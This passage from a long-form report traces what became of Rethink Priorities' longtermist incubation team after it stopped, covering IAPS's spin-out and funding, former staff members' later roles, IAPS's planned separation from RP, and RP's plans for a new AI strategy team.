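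Much of the money for incubation itself seems to have come slightly later, in 2026. Seldon Labs planned to run its second accelerator, for five to ten AI security start-ups, from January to April that year, and it raised $355,000, according to Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* page. Surplus, a new three-month incubator for software start-ups, raised $1.5 million for its first batch, according to *Find funding fast*.

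Coefficient Giving went further with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team, and $2 million to $20 million to launch. Even the smallest of these grants is about three times what RP set aside for its one project. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* programme aims to match people's salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and develop a plan. This closely resembles the founder-in-residence programme RP had wanted to try.

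Funders' attitudes changed along with their budgets. Oehlsen wrote that Coefficient Giving's job includes helping to create important organisations that don't exist yet. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of its staff described identifying a gap, recruiting a strong founder and helping the project start quickly, much as RP's team had tried to do. The post lists grantmakers' time as the main constraint. One unconvinced commenter named five existing organisations that they said could make good use of another $10 million. The staff member replied that groups like these might be waiting for a review, or might want money from other funders to avoid depending on one.

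RP's team might still not have won funding if it had waited. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* page calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", so finding strong founders is still a concern, and the funder now does much of the searching itself. The first Navigators group is for people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, and RP's generalists mostly lacked that experience. Coefficient Giving also tells would-be founders that some projects fit better inside an existing organisation, as the anonymous commenter had argued in response to Snodin.

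## Where the work and the staff went

While Snodin's team was looking for founders, RP's other longtermist team, AIGS, was becoming a think tank in its own right. By mid-November 2023, it had a new name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and its own website and research agendas. IAPS soon raised far more money than the incubation work ever had, and at least two former members of the General Longtermism team later worked there.

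### How AIGS became IAPS

The new think tank's mission was to reduce the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. In IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, it planned to do this through research that led to concrete recommendations, and by helping people in AI governance to coordinate and to recruit. Some of its work would be long-term research, and some would be quick briefings for decision-makers with immediate questions. It would publish only part of it. IAPS started with three teams:

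- The AI regulation team worked on US standards, regulations and laws. It asked, for example, how the government should set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how officials could update the rules quickly without making them badly. It looked for lessons in other regulated industries.
- The compute governance team studied ways of managing access to the chips and computing power that advanced AI needs. It was concentrating on US export controls, what effect they were having and which changes might be feasible.
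- The third team covered China and international governance, including possible international agreements on the most advanced AI.

IAPS had considerable control over this agenda. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the research agendas as IAPS's own. IAPS also had its own policy of refusing money from for-profit organisations and any other money it thought might compromise its independence.

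But IAPS was still legally part of RP, which acted as its fiscal sponsor. RP's operations department ran its administration, and IAPS answered to RP's board. In December 2025, IAPS staff still got their health insurance and other benefits through RP, according to Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025). IAPS could choose its own research, but RP's board presumably had the final say on serious matters.

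Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to the new think tank, apparently in January 2024, and added $828,049 in April. Both grants were for salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development. Together they came to about $3.7 million, more than three times what RP had attributed to existential security in all of 2023.

The first grant came within about six weeks of Snodin's post about giving up incubation, which suggests that money for AI work at RP had not run out. However, AIGS may have applied for the grant long before December.

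### The "new banner"

RP disclosed much less about what happened to the Existential Security Team. On 12 March 2024, a reader called MHR commented on RP's summary of 2023 and expressed surprise that RP no longer listed anybody under existential security or AIGS. MHR asked whether RP was leaving all such work to the organisations it supported through Special Projects, and whether it passed any unrestricted donations on to them.

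Peter Wildeford replied on 3 May, more than seven weeks later. He wrote that Rethink Priorities was still involved in AI and existential risk through its own Worldview Investigations team and Special Projects. People from the two former teams were now working under the "new banner", and he thought this left them better placed to have the impact RP wanted. Special Projects was supporting more than 50 staff on AI-related projects, and RP helped these projects with fundraising, communications and strategy.

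This vague statement is the closest RP seems to have come to announcing that the team had closed. AIGS's new banner was clearly IAPS, but Wildeford didn't say what the Existential Security Team's was or name any of the team's members. The team had only four people at the end, so nearly all of the 50 staff must have come from elsewhere, including IAPS and probably groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. The number is good evidence that RP was supporting a lot of AI work, but poor evidence that much of the team's own work had survived.

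RP launched its Worldview Investigations team in 2023 to study how to compare causes, using philosophy and quantitative models. The team has since worked on other subjects, including whether AI systems could be conscious. Some of this work bears on existential risk, but the team does research rather than trying to start new projects, so it did not replace the General Longtermism team either.

Wildeford said that RP did not give unrestricted money to special projects, so anyone who wanted to support one had to restrict their gift to it. An unrestricted gift could still help pay for the Worldview Investigations team.

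This mattered because RP had publicly described its work quite differently six months earlier. In November 2023, AI and existential security together made up about a third of its spending. A donor who read that description could reasonably have expected an unrestricted gift to help with both. RP did tell donors at the time that they could restrict gifts to one area, and that it would not offset a restricted gift for longtermist work by moving unrestricted money elsewhere. But donors who gave without restrictions, hoping to support the two teams, would have needed to change their instructions by the following spring, and might not have known.

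Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a $572,000 grant in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total included $300,000 from a matching pledge. RP was the charity that received the money, but the grant was restricted to IAPS.

### The projects RP still supported

Special Projects continued part of the work the General Longtermism team had set out to do. Davis, kierangreig and colleagues (2025) reported in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* that it was sponsoring eight projects, which together expected to spend about $7.7 million that year. It had the equivalent of four full-time staff, and supporting the projects cost about $650,000. The projects' fees covered the programme's costs, so it didn't need unrestricted money.

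It also had an easier job than Snodin's team, which had to find both founders and ideas. Forty groups asked about sponsorship in 2025, and a group that asks for a sponsor usually has a founder and an idea already.

The Vista Institute for AI Policy, one of the sponsored projects, brings together people working on law and AI policy. Its co-director, Aishwarya Saxena, took that role after the team had recruited her to start its student policy programme, the team's only outside launch. In 2025 Vista ran an in-person workshop and two online courses, with 85 participants in total. Saxena wrote that support from Special Projects had been "essential" for setting up Vista's programmes, and that Special Projects staff had hired Vista's director of program strategy.

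Davis and colleagues don't connect Vista with the 2023 incubation work, so Vista may be a later version of the student programme or a separate venture. Either way, one of the two founders the team picked was still running an AI policy organisation almost two years after she was due to start. This is better evidence for the team's judgement of founders than the launch, though it concerns only one person. According to RP, Vista's courses made participants more confident in applying the law to AI and more likely to pursue careers in AI policy. RP didn't explain how this was measured or report whether any participants had found such jobs.

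### Where the staff went

Wildeford, who had overseen the Existential Security Team, stepped down as co-CEO of RP in July 2024, leaving Marcus Davis as sole CEO. He stayed at RP to work on AI projects and continued as Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS. RP attributed the change to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Wildeford had written in May that he was spending almost all of his time on AI, so the change seems to have made his existing focus official.

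He later became IAPS's Chief Strategy Officer. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director* announced this alongside several other appointments. The announcement is undated, but on IAPS's website it comes between a piece on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, and a review of that year. Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department.

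Renan Araujo became Director of Programs in the same reshuffle. Of the team's four final members, Araujo has the best-documented later career. According to IAPS, Araujo had before that been a research manager at RP and then led IAPS's international strategy team, and was still Director of Programs in November 2026. For Araujo, at least, the result was much like the merger with AIGS that Zhang had considered in late 2022.

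Araujo's job again involves starting new projects. In a 2026 advertisement for a *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, IAPS said it planned to incubate at least two more programmes in the second half of the year and double the size of its AI policy fellowship. The programmes team would grow from four people to about ten. One idea was a year-long residency that would give people with a track record and a project of their own a budget and access to IAPS's contacts.

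This resembles the founder-in-residence scheme that RP never managed to fund, except that residents would arrive with an idea. IAPS also has advantages that Snodin's team lacked, including a 45-seat office in Washington and a fellowship that attracts thousands of applicants. IAPS wrote that it had "more good ideas for programs than capacity to run them". These were still plans, so it is too early to judge the results.

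By May 2026, Zhang, the team's first leader, was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, according to its biography of him, *Linch Zhang*. He was also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to longtermist projects, and wrote a newsletter, The Linchpin, on epistemology, economics and evolutionary biology. The biography doesn't give the date he left RP, and his role at the fund may have ended since.

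Joe O'Brien, a former fellow on the General Longtermism team, was publishing at IAPS by May 2026. *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) proposes ways for the US government to respond to the national security risks of AI. Max Räuker, another former fellow, moved to AI governance work, but it is less clear where he went.

Less is known about the other three members of the final team. It is unclear what Snodin did after stepping back. Wildeford's reply implies that Marie Buhl and Jam Kraprayoon were still working under the new name in May 2024, but it was about two whole teams, so it doesn't show what either of them was doing.

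### IAPS's separation from RP

By late 2025, RP expected IAPS to become a fully separate organisation in 2026. RP said both organisations thought they could have more impact apart, partly because they had different operational needs.

IAPS's growth makes the operational reason easy to believe. *Finance Manager* (2026), its January 2026 advertisement for its first dedicated finance employee, forecast an annual budget of about $10 million and about 50 staff by the end of the year. IAPS wanted legal entities in both the United States and the United Kingdom so it could hire and sponsor visas in either country. RP's own core budget for 2026, excluding IAPS and Special Projects, was $7.5 million assuming no growth. If IAPS had stayed, RP would have been administering a think tank with a larger budget than its own. Preparing for the separation had already put extra demands on RP's operations staff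 in 2025.

The think tank's work had changed too. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes its purpose as helping policymakers and companies "protect innovation" while dealing with the risks and opportunities of AI, particularly for national security and geopolitics. Computing power and international strategy are still among its main subjects, but "frontier security", which includes cyberattacks and preparing for emergencies, has replaced AI regulation as the third.

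The January job advertisement gave summer 2026 as the date for the separation. In mid-May, IAPS's website still described IAPS as an RP-sponsored project. The January advertisement had twice named RP as the sponsor, but the one with a September deadline doesn't mention RP. This is weak evidence that the separation went ahead. Neither organisation seems to have announced its completion by early December 2026.

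### RP's plan for another AI team

As IAPS prepared to leave, RP planned a new AI team of its own. The team would look for gaps in the work on AI risk, advise funders and other organisations, and help launch projects to fill some of those gaps. Possible projects included ways for AI companies to share information with each other, monitoring of AI risks, and institutions to hold AI developers accountable.

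This was close to what the Existential Security Team had been trying to do, and people asked why RP needed it when IAPS already existed. RP answered that IAPS mostly worked on AI policy in Washington, which left plenty of other work to do. RP thought it might be especially well placed to incubate new groups and explore new research areas.

The first part of that answer is convincing, but the second is harder to assess. RP had gained experience sponsoring AI projects since giving up incubation, but most of the people who had tried to find founders had apparently moved on or stepped back, and Araujo was now at IAPS.

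Davis and colleagues asked for $270,000 to employ two full-time researchers for a year, or $525,000 for a team of four. The smaller budget would pay for initial analyses, publications and a little work with outside organisations. Only the larger budget explicitly allowed for incubation. Snodin's rough estimate for 2023 implies that four people working only on incubation would launch one or two projects a year, but this team would also have research to do. At the end of September 2025, RP had set aside only $15,000 for the team.

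Hiring began on 20 November, when RP's Kieran Greig used *kierangreig's Quick takes* (2025) to invite expressions of interest from analysts. On 28 January 2026 he advertised for someone to lead the team. Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead* offered $120,000 to $200,000 a year, with a deadline of 8 February. That salary alone would have used up 44% to 74% of the smaller budget. The new leader would also have to raise money, so the team's finances were evidently not settled.

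RP required experience in strategic research on AI or a related policy area, but listed familiarity with incubation only as an advantage. This fits a team that would start with research, but it is odd for one that was also supposed to launch organisations, given Snodin's advice to get experience as a founder first. RP doesn't seem to have announced that it filled the post, and it is unclear whether the team ever started work.
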